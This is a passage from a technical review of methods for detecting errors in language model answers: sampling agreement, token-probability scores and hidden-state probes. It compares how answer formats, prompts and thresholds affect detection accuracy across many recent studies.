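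In tests of four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on free-text science and trivia questions, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples far better than self-consistent ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across all the models and both sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. When all the samples match, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can only have the same entropy as the error or higher.

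Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in nine models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. So a larger model is wrong less often, but sampling misses a larger share of its errors.

For this reason, errors on questions about popular misconceptions are especially hard to detect by sampling. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark made up of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average, but the difference was too small to be much use.

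A second model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues tried five other models, and each repeated at most 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. Labels may weaken this check, though, because two models that both miss a four-option question have only three wrong letters to choose from. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong letter 50% to 71% of the time. The models' general preferences for certain letters would produce 27% to 38% agreement, so the excess suggests shared misconceptions or faulty questions. These figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair of models.

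Stronger models also repeat their errors. In Ding's main study, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on one letter in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. A smaller check on 48 questions found the same problem in Claude Opus 4.7, with 36% wrong. Some of these answers may actually be right, since Ding suspects that the answer key is faulty for a minority of the questions. On those questions, a right answer that the model repeats every time looks exactly like a self-consistent error.

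Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They measured consistency across altered versions of a prompt, such as rewordings, translations or shuffled options, instead of repeating the same prompt. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. By their counts, a filter that kept only answers that met this threshold would keep 90% of all answers and reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would still let most of the errors through.

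Ku's LSAT results are often more favorable to error detection than Ku's conclusion that frontier models typically repeat a wrong answer in all five samples. The six strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, did give five identical answers on 89% to 95% of the 1,037 questions. But GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and on 18 of these the majority of its five answers was right, so the five can't have been identical. Flagging all of the roughly 75 questions on which GPT-5 gave mixed answers would therefore have caught at least 18 of its 28 errors. Ku's conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 better, since the majority vote corrected only 9 of its 30 errors.

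### Sampling in a deployed model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited Apple's on-device language model, which other developers can use. The model has about 3 billion parameters, and developers can't see its probabilities or hidden states. Its stated confidence didn't help detect errors, because it stayed near 99% whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement among five sampled answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions and 0.79 on math word problems. No signal from a single answer did better than 0.68.

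Pandey and colleagues then withheld answers whenever the samples disagreed too much. On factual questions, this raised the accuracy of the answers shown from 43% to 83%, but left only 28% of the questions answered. It worked best on 76 questions with false premises, such as those about things that don't exist, where the share of confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. Sampling may work so much better here than on misconceptions because an invented detail is likely to differ from one sample to the next.

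Most of the audit used Apple's version of constrained decoding, but the AUROCs above come from free-form answers. Pandey and colleagues switched because constrained decoding suppressed the written reasoning that one of the other signals needed. They didn't measure agreement under both settings, so a developer can't learn from the audit whether sampling would work as well on structured output.

### Comparing open and closed questions

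Most of these studies test sampling in a single format. Three include both closed questions, which come with answer options, and open ones, but use different questions for each format. The measures also differ between studies, so the table below is only useful for comparing the two columns within each row.

| Study and measure | Closed questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, correlation between agreement and correctness (higher is better for detection) | 0.20–0.38 | 0.31–0.59 |
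| *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, average AUROC of semantic entropy (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues, share of wrong answers that were highly consistent (lower is better) | 48–60% | 83% |

In the first two rows, errors are easier to detect on open questions. Ding's open questions are competition math problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For every model and prompt, agreement predicted correctness better on these problems than on the four-option science questions. The guessing ceiling probably explains part of the difference, since a model rarely guesses a number in that range correctly.

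The second row is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the closed questions in that evaluation come from TruthfulQA, while the open ones come from three other benchmarks. *The Confidence Manifold* had the model answer TruthfulQA questions in free text and got an AUROC of 0.58, lower than the 0.69 with options. The two studies used different models, but this suggests that much of the gap comes from the misconceptions TruthfulQA targets rather than from the options.

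The row from Zhang and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, so asking for a free answer doesn't guarantee that wrong answers will vary. Their open questions require calculations from financial tables, and 271 of the 327 errors on them (83%) were highly consistent, compared with about half to three-fifths of the errors on the three multiple-choice sets. Perhaps a model that misreads a table misreads it the same way each time, although they didn't test this.

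Closed questions also allow detectors that need a fixed list of options. In *A Systematic Evaluation*, a method called T3 has the model argue for each option and then state probabilities after seeing all the arguments. On the closed questions, T3 had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. A developer who needs the model to answer with labels may therefore gain more from changing the detector than from drawing more samples.

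*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) is the only one of these studies that asks the same questions in both formats. It takes multiple-choice questions about audio recordings, removes the options, and applies corresponding uncertainty measures to both versions. Asking the models to verify their own answers worked only modestly with options and remained weak without them. Some questions make no sense without their options, so the study dropped 78 of 1,000 questions from one benchmark and 1,181 of 5,000 from another. A similar comparison on text should report how many questions were dropped, since the remaining ones may not be typical of what users ask.

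## Detecting errors from token probabilities

A detector that samples a label ten times is estimating probabilities that the model computed before it wrote the first label. A token-probability detector reads those probabilities from a single answer. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, measured how much this can reduce the sampling needed. They had GPT-4o choose between Pampers and Huggies diapers at 16 different prices, 1,000 times per price, and recorded both the brand it chose and the probability of each brand at the token where it chose. To estimate to within 10% how strongly price affected the choice, they needed 93 runs per price if they counted choices, but only 5 if they averaged the probabilities. Asking the model to state its probabilities was not a substitute, because the stated chance of buying Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price, although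 the model chose Pampers almost every time below 30 cents and about half the time at 34 cents.

The saving depends on knowing which token to read. When the answer is a sentence rather than a one-token label, the detector has to combine the probabilities of a dozen or more tokens into one score.

### Four ways to score an answer

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens of its answer. The usual scores are:

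- the first-token probability, p₁
- the sequence probability, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- the length-normalized probability, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities
- the probability of the least likely token, min(p₁, …, pₙ)

A low score marks an answer as suspect. Some detectors use the entropy at a token instead of its probability. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many alternatives.

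For a one-token label, all four scores are the same number. In a sentence they can be far apart. Suppose a model gives a doubtful answer token a probability of 0.30. As a label, it scores 0.30. Put the same token into a 12-token sentence whose other tokens are all at 0.98, and the length-normalized probability is

(0.30 × 0.98¹¹)^(1/12) ≈ 0.89.

This dilution doesn't reduce AUROC if every sentence has the same length and equally predictable words around the answer, because all the scores rise together and keep their order. But sentences vary in their wording. Suppose another 12-token sentence gives a right answer, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the answer token, 0.5 to each of two words of phrasing, and 0.98 to each remaining token. Both sentences begin with a predictable word.

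| Score | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token alone | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| First token | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sequence probability | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Least likely token | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The sequence probability and the length-normalized probability both rank the wrong answer as safer. The probability of the least likely token ranks the answers correctly, but only by luck, since it would fail if one of the wording choices had a probability of 0.2.

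Many tokens in real text are easy to predict. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, estimates that the model is uncertain at roughly 20% of the positions in a response. At the other positions, the top candidate often has a probability above 0.9. The paper therefore averages over only the most uncertain fifth of positions.

Normalizing by length removes the sequence probability's bias against long answers but can introduce another bias, according to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025). The effect of normalizing depends on the task. With short answers to questions about images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that normalizing the probabilities inside its detector changed AUROC by at most 0.01. On math problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that normalizing made the likelihood score worse. Longer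 solutions were more often wrong, so the bias against long answers had helped the score detect errors.

Even labels can have this problem if some are longer than others, though single letters avoid it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the label "Business & Finance", in which "Finance" is nearly certain once the model has written "Business &". If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99, the label's length-normalized score is 0.72. That is higher than the score of a one-token label such as "Sports" at 0.50, even though the model gave "Business" a lower probability than "Sports".

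*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also proposed a compromise that averages the token probabilities within each word and then takes the confidence of the least confident pair of neighboring words. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, this word-pair score had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the least likely token and 0.62 for the length-normalized probability.

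Some of that gap may come from the grading. Qiao and colleagues marked answers by their similarity to a reference, and Santilli and colleagues found that graders of this kind tend to penalize length. A long answer is more likely to contain an improbable word, which lowers the least-likely-token and word-pair scores, while its many predictable words raise the average, or length-normalized, probability. If the grader marks long answers wrong, the first two scores look better than they are and the average looks worse. This would help explain why the length-normalized probability fell far below chance in places, to 0.32 for Llama-2-7B on one conversational question set. On 899 longer responses that people had checked for errors, the word-pair score still did best but reached only 0.59. The length-normalized probability scored 0.47 and the least likely token 0.43, so neither was useful for text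 of that length.

### Finding the tokens that carry the answer

The obvious remedy for dilution is to score only the tokens that contain the answer. If the format puts the answer first, the detector can score the first token, but it has to check that this token is part of the answer, because it may belong to a preliminary comment (*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, 2025). In Sun and Zhang's free-form responses, such as "I would choose to buy Pampers", the deciding token came about six tokens in on average, and its position varied a lot.

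To find the answer's tokens, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) extracts the answer as a string and maps it back to the generated tokens, then averages their log-probabilities. Sun and Zhang instead list the tokens that identify each option and take the first one that appears. The list needs care because formatting can change how an option is tokenized. GPT-4o, for example, began the brand name with the token "P" when it put the name in bold and with "Pamp" when it didn't. The model may also mention an option before deciding, so their tool can be set to wait for a marker such as "Answer:". For less regular responses, they give a second model the token sequence and ask it for the position where the choice became clear.

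A detector may need to score only part of the phrase it finds. For the earlier question about the Earth and the Sun, it should score "summer" alone, because the probability of the whole phrase also depends on the choice between "during" and "in". Picking out the right word requires some knowledge of what the answers look like, which is easier to have when the format is fixed.

The remedy also works only if the probabilities of the answer tokens still reflect the model's uncertainty. Constrained decoding can alter these probabilities. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) also found that they were strongly overconfident when the answer followed written reasoning.

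### How the prompt changes the score

The probabilities of an answer's tokens depend on the text before them. To isolate this effect, Kim and Kang kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text before the answer. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, token probabilities were better at ranking the answers by correctness after the prompt that had produced them than after the bare question.

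The level of the scores, which were length-normalized probabilities, changed even more. When the answer was scored after the bare question, the average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the model looked underconfident. When the answer was scored in its original position, after the full instructions and the word "Guess:", the average score was above accuracy in all 20.

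To find the cause, Kim and Kang added the instructions one part at a time:

| Text before the answer | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| The same, plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| The same, plus a template for the guess | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| The same, plus a request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

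The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference, even when the marker stayed as "Answer:" until the last step. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply mattered much less, changing AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.549.

A likely explanation is that a chat model usually answers a bare question in a sentence or two, so a reply consisting only of a name is improbable even if that name is far more probable than any other. The score would then partly measure whether the reply has the usual form, and the instruction to be brief removes that source of variation. A follow-up test by Kim and Kang fits this explanation. They collected a second set of answers using only the short-guess instruction, and token probabilities ranked these best when computed after the same prompt, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot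 and 0.573 after the bare question.

AUROC also rose in every combination tested with four larger models, of 14 to 72 billion parameters, and the effect was at least as large as with the smaller models. With base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. Kim and Kang did not test closed models.

The prompt seems to matter less when models answer with a label. When they chose among four options by letter, switching prompts changed the AUROC difference between token probabilities and stated confidence by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for free answers. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, with changes of 0.12 to 0.17. The plainer of the two prompts already told the model to give only a letter, and that kind of instruction had accounted for most of the earlier effect. The smaller average change may therefore come more from the instruction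 than from the label.

### Resetting the alarm after a prompt edit

A team that flags every answer scoring below 0.5 would flag most answers, right or wrong, if the scores were like those Kim and Kang measured after the bare question. In the original slot, right answers averaged 0.833 and wrong ones 0.658, so the average wrong answer would not be flagged. Calibration error wouldn't reveal this change, because it counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike. It was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 in the original slot.

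Few teams would make such a drastic edit without testing it, but small edits can also weaken an alarm. The prompt in the last row of the table above adds only a request for a probability, which a developer could easily include to improve error detection. AUROC hardly changed, so the detector would show little change in an offline test. But the average score rose from 0.663 to 0.732, so an alarm with its old threshold would flag fewer answers.

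Kim and Kang held the answers fixed, but in a real system the edit would change the answers as well as their scores, so the net effect is hard to predict. To be safe, after any edit to the prompt, even one that only rewords the format instruction, the team should generate new answers, grade them, and choose the threshold again at the same false alarm rate. Between edits, the team can monitor the share of answers flagged, which requires no grading. A sudden change in that share suggests that the scores have shifted, though a change in what users ask could also cause it.

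Grading fresh answers need not take long. Ma and colleagues recalibrated token probabilities with isotonic regression, which maps each score to an estimated accuracy without reversing the order of any two answers. About 50 graded answers substantially reduced the calibration error for open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on math problems with written reasoning. The method needed fewer examples on harder problems because they produced more errors to learn from. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three errors in 50 answers, so its developer should grade more.

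Reusing a mapping fitted for another model or on earlier problems is risky. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mapping fitted on easy problems reduced the calibration error on hard ones by 0.21, but a mapping fitted on the hard problems raised the error on the easy ones by 0.19. Applying Qwen3-4B's mapping to Llama-3.1-8B on the same easy problems raised the error by 0.46 compared with not recalibrating.

### Short answers with and without options

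On short factual questions, the probabilities at a single token position can detect errors as well as ten sampled answers can. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skip any spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", then compute the entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at the first remaining position. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. The average AUROC was 0.820 for this first-token score, 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples, and 0.700 for stated confidence. Sampling also required about eleven times as much generation. The first-token score was clearly better than sampling in only some of the six combinations of model and dataset.

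Combining the first-token score with the sampling score added only 0.021 to the AUROC, as one would expect if both detect mostly the same errors. The small gain also means that token probabilities offer little protection against self-consistent errors. Gabriel and Wang say they don't expect their score to catch falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability.

The method suits questions whose answers begin with the important word, such as a person's name. It would do worse on an answer like "during the summer", where the first token is "during" even after punctuation is skipped. It would also miss uncertainty that appears later in the answer, as when a model gives "George" a high probability but splits the next token between "V" and "VI". A developer using a commercial API may not be able to see 100 alternatives per token. Sun and Zhang could get at most 20 from OpenAI.

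Short answers also make the sequence probability more useful. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) ask for answers "as briefly as possible", draw five samples, and add up the probabilities of the distinct answers. The remaining probability is the chance of an answer that did not appear in the samples. In their example, the sampled answers to a question about a coronation march account for 80% of the total probability in one case and 40% in the other. The model is less certain in the second case, but ordinary semantic entropy gives both the same score because it rescales the observed shares to add up to 1.

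This calculation has to include the token that ends the answer, because otherwise the probability of "queen elizabeth" would also include that of "queen elizabeth ii". The answers also have to be short. A 50-token answer with an average token probability of 0.9 has a sequence probability of about 0.005, so five samples would miss almost all of the total probability even if none of the model's uncertainty were about the facts.

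*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* tested four open models on audio questions with and without answer options. With options, the probability of the most likely first token had an average AUROC of 0.740 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.708 for ten-sample entropy. Removing the options on four of the benchmarks reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 36.6%. When the published results for those four are averaged, the AUROC of first-token entropy falls from 0.74 to 0.68, while that of ten-sample entropy barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.70.

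Without options, entropy at the most uncertain token in the response had an average AUROC of 0.694 and did better than entropy at the first token in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was for Audio Flamingo 3 on a benchmark of multi-step questions, where the most uncertain token had an AUROC of 0.687 and the first token 0.586. This is consistent with Gabriel and Wang's results, because the audio study measures entropy at the very first token the model writes, which in an open answer may well be "The", while Gabriel and Wang use the first token with content and questions with very short answers.

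The drop in the first-token score is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a small language model graded the open answers and its mistakes would pull AUROC toward 0.5. But those mistakes would also affect the AUROC of ten-sample entropy, which hardly fell. So labels seem to help the first-token detector in particular, by putting the whole decision into the token it reads.

### When short formats produce overconfidence

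Shortening the answer can also change the decision. Sun and Zhang repeated their diaper experiment but told the model to answer in a single word. This made the deciding token easy for a detector to locate, because it always came first. But the curve showing how often the model chose Pampers at each price became "sharper and more saturated", with the rates moving closer to always or never. They advise against limiting answers to one word just to make the probabilities easier to read.

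Neither brand is a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether the limit makes errors harder to detect. It does show that the probability of a one-word answer can't be used as an estimate of the probability the model would have given the same choice in a sentence. If the limit moves the probabilities of both wrong and right answers closer to 1, a threshold chosen on free-form responses will miss more errors.

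When an answer format raises token probabilities, the effect on error detection depends on whether the scores keep their order. If right answers rise to 0.99 and wrong ones to 0.95, the AUROC can stay the same, and a few dozen graded answers are enough to recalibrate the scores. If both rise so close to 1 that the scores are practically tied, recalibration cannot separate them. A developer can check for this by plotting the scores of right and wrong answers separately before choosing the format.

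A list of options can also leave the model without a good way to express doubt. One of the four audio benchmarks, AQUA-Bench, includes questions that the recording can't answer or for which the right option is missing. Removing the options on this benchmark raised accuracy from 49.9% to 59.4% and the average AUROC of first-token entropy from 0.65 to 0.71. For one model, Phi-4-multimodal, the AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.73. Removing the options doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the version without options used a somewhat different selection of questions, and some of its prompts hinted that the model could abstain. But on the other three benchmarks, where nearly every question has an answer, first-token entropy detected errors better with the options than without them.

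## Detecting errors from hidden states

A probe reads the model's hidden state, an intermediate result in the calculation of token probabilities. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state is a list of 3,584 numbers for each token at each layer. These numbers can contain signs of an error that barely affect the next token's probability. But a probe has to read them at particular tokens, and the response format determines which tokens the response contains.

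### Building a probe

To build a probe, a team generates answers in the format that the product will use, grades them, and records the hidden state h at one layer and token for each answer. Any bias in the grades, such as ROUGE-L's bias against long answers, carries over to the probe. A logistic regression then finds a weight for each number in h, and a constant b, so that

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

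comes out high for wrong answers and low for right ones. To get w·h, multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results.

The team then tests the probe on questions that it did not train on.

If h had only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.2, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −1, the sum would be 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2, and the probability of error would be about 0.77. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers. It takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

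The best layer to probe has to be found by trial. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) searched the layers of three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For probes that read the end of the answer, the best layer was typically 15 layers before the last on trivia questions with brief answers, but only 3 before the last on multiple-choice medical questions. The two question sets differ in more than format, but a layer chosen for short phrases may be a poor choice for multiple-choice labels.

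### Which token to read

A probe can read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It can also wait for the token that contains the answer, or for the last token of the response. For the question about when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the wrong answer "summer" gives these choices:

| Response format | Token the model writes right after the prompt | Token containing the answer | Last token |
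|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B | B | B |
| Phrase | during | summer | summer |
| Sentence | The | summer | the full stop |

When the answer must be a label, the model computes the probabilities of A, B, C and D from the hidden state at the last prompt token, so a probe on that state reads the model's choice of answer. If the answer must be a sentence, the model uses the hidden state at that position to choose the sentence's first word, such as "The".

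The best-known result on token choice comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which probed every layer at each token from the end of the question to the end of the response. Errors were easiest to detect at the "exact answer tokens", such as "summer" in the sentence above, and the last of these tokens worked better than the first. The signal rose again near the end of the response but stayed weaker than at the answer tokens, so a probe on "summer" should detect errors better than one on the full stop.

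*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses the same answer tokens and adds the corresponding tokens in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question about the state's capital. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that nobody knows in advance which token matters. It shows that probes built for the last token confidently classify a statement as true or false at words like "the", "city" and "of", before the statement has claimed anything. A probe returns a score for any hidden state, including one unrelated to the answer.

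An answer of several paragraphs may mix true and false claims, so scoring a single token is not enough. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, therefore score every token. A name, date or citation gets the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". For training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check each item by web search. Its labels matched a human's on 84% of 50 sampled items.

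A linear probe of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct items, the probe detected 65% of the made-up ones. On short trivia answers, where the answer was the only item to score, it detected 86%.

### Reading the prompt before the model answers

A probe on the prompt can predict an error before the model generates an answer. The system can then look up more information, pass the question to a stronger model, or decline to answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compares probes that read only the prompt with probes that read the finished answer. The simplest probe averages the hidden states of all the tokens. The attention probe, which learns how much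 weight to give each token, works better.

The table shows the average AUROC over two to five open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. The figures are for attention probes, except in the second row, which uses the simple probe as a fairer guide because the attention probe learned nothing with one of the two models.

| Dataset and form of the answer | Reading the prompt | Reading the answer |
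|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes or no | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MMLU-Pro, one of ten letters | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD, a phrase from a passage | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions, a phrase from a passage | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, a phrase that requires combining facts | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| RAGTruth, a long answer based on documents | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that reading the prompt works best when the answer is short and constrained. The results on yes-or-no questions fit this conclusion well. The ten-option results fit it only in part, because the early probe did no worse than the late one but neither was very good. The three phrase datasets all ask for a short answer, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.62 must come from the questions or the passages rather than the format. On long answers, the early probe again did no worse than the late one, though both were weak. When the answer is a label,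 a developer can reasonably expect an early probe to do about as well as a late one, because the answer is nearly settled by the end of the prompt, but how well both probes do depends on the questions.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also tried training the probes on the share of wrong answers among ten samples, instead of on a single answer marked right or wrong. This raised the average AUROC of the early probes by 0.02 to 0.03 on the three phrase datasets. On the ten-option questions, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 0.74 to 0.57, so a training method that helps in one format can hurt in another.

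### Predicting disagreement between samples

An earlier kind of probe can be trained without marking any answers right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and trained a probe to predict whether it was high or low. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it is applied to the last prompt token, though the results are then slightly worse.

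Kossen and colleagues tested probes on short answers of about 15 characters and single-sentence answers of about 100. The probes could predict semantic entropy in both formats, but with sentences they more often did best in the middle layers. They suggest this is because the last layers mostly predict the next token, which in a sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer.

Semantic entropy probes outperformed probes trained on right and wrong answers mainly on datasets that the probes had not been trained on, by 0.08 to 0.11 AUROC with short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 with sentences. On familiar datasets, the two kinds performed about equally well. Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than either kind of probe, but took about ten times as much computation.

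These probes probably share the main weakness of sampling. A self-consistent error has low semantic entropy, so the probe learns from its training labels to treat it as safe.

Probes can also learn the format instead of the uncertainty. In one biomedical dataset, many questions call for a yes or no, which keeps the entropy low. Kossen and colleagues think that a probe on Llama-2-7B got very high scores there largely by recognizing the yes-or-no questions. Any probe trained on a mixture of formats can take a similar shortcut if the model is wrong more often in one format than in another. Computing AUROC separately within each format would rule this out.

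### Moving a probe between formats

Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On short trivia answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they trained on. Short-to-long transfer would be the more convenient direction, because short answers take much less work to grade.

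Obeso and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, not the type of probe, but they did not isolate the cause. It may be variety, since a long answer contains names, dates and citations in many positions, along with plenty of ordinary words that the probe must learn to ignore, while a short answer contains one item to judge. It may also be that a probe trained on short answers learns which questions are hard, which is enough to rank answers to different trivia questions but not to separate a true date from a false one in the same reply. Both explanations are conjecture, and differences in topic may also contribute.

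Transfer can be much worse than this. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. The datasets required brief trivia answers, step-by-step math solutions, and multiple-choice answers to medical questions. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57 on the held-out dataset. Similar probes on the two larger Qwen3 models scored 0.70 to 0.78 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that transfer failed because the datasets differ in answer format and type of error, but they also differ in subject matter.

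The best evidence on format alone comes from Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They showed models of 7 to 14 billion parameters a question and the model's own answer, then asked whether the answer was correct. The model had to reply with Yes or No, with a letter, or in a sentence. A probe read the hidden state just before the reply. A probe built on Yes/No replies came within 0.009 AUROC, on average, of probes built for the letters or the sentence. So the form of the reply hardly affects how well a probe detects errors when the questions and the meaning of the reply stay the same.

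The Yes/No probe did much worse when the meaning of the reply changed. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", its score fell from 0.815 to 0.650, although a probe built for the new question scored 0.805. With Qwen2.5-32B it fell to 0.42, worse than chance. The drop occurred mostly in the later layers. Halfway through the network, the probe did almost equally well with the original question (0.786) and the negated one (0.783). Jang and colleagues brought the final-layer probe back to 0.802 by removing the parts of the hidden state that changed with the instructions, but most developers would find it easier to keep the meaning of "yes" the same.

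How a probe is fitted also affects how well it detects errors. Jang and colleagues mostly used a simple probe whose weights are the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. They also tried logistic regression with different penalties on large weights. With the strongest penalty, AUROC was 0.82 on Yes/No replies and 0.80 when the model had to reply B for correct and A for incorrect. With a much weaker penalty, the default in the widely used scikit-learn software, AUROC was 0.79 and 0.62. A developer who tested only Yes/No replies would see the loss of 0.03 but miss the loss of 0.18 on A/B replies.

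This experiment also suggests a workaround. Asking the model to judge its answer raised the probe's AUROC from 0.741 at the last token of the answer to 0.818 just before the model's reply to that question. A product could answer users in any format and then ask the model the same Yes/No question without showing it to them, so that the probe can always be applied at the same position. This takes some extra computation, and the probe would still need testing on each format because the answers themselves would differ.

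### What a probe adds to the visible output

A probe can have a high AUROC and still not be worth having, because the output may already contain most of the same information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector that doesn't use hidden states. It combines the text of the prompt and answer, the answer's length and form, token probabilities, and agreement between samples. They then measured how much adding a probe improved the detector.

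The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalog number. The answer counts as wrong if it includes a number that doesn't exist, and the probe reads the tokens of the catalog number. The other task is multiple choice, and the probe reads the answer letter.

| Model and task | AUROC without hidden states | AUROC with hidden states | Gain |
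|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The gains on the open task are very small, partly because little improvement was possible. The same catalog numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, and with Qwen the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Few products have errors that are so easy to recognize from the text. In all four rows, the gains are 14% to 17% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The result is therefore weak evidence that probes are useless for open answers in general.

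The multiple-choice results show a clearer effect of format. Qwen usually replied with a bare letter, while Llama tended to explain its choice. Adding the probe to a detector that used only the text of the chosen option raised Llama's AUROC by 0.060. The gain shrank to 0.039 when the detector also used the explanation. Qwen's gain hardly changed, because its replies contained little besides the chosen option. A probe seems to add the most when the format elicits little text beyond the answer itself.

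The detector without hidden states relied partly on repeated sampling, which may be too expensive for some teams. Removing the sampling and token-probability signals increased the probe's contribution but made the combined detector worse overall.

Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a better detector. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, a small classifier trained on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a score based on the average token probability. The classifier did even better on tool calls. On multiple-choice reading questions in several languages, the two were nearly equal, at 0.69 for the classifier and 0.70 for the token-probability score. The classifier was also trained on graded examples from each dataset, which the token-probability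 score doesn't need. Several other detectors that used hidden states did worse than both on question answering, and semantic entropy probes varied from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the model.

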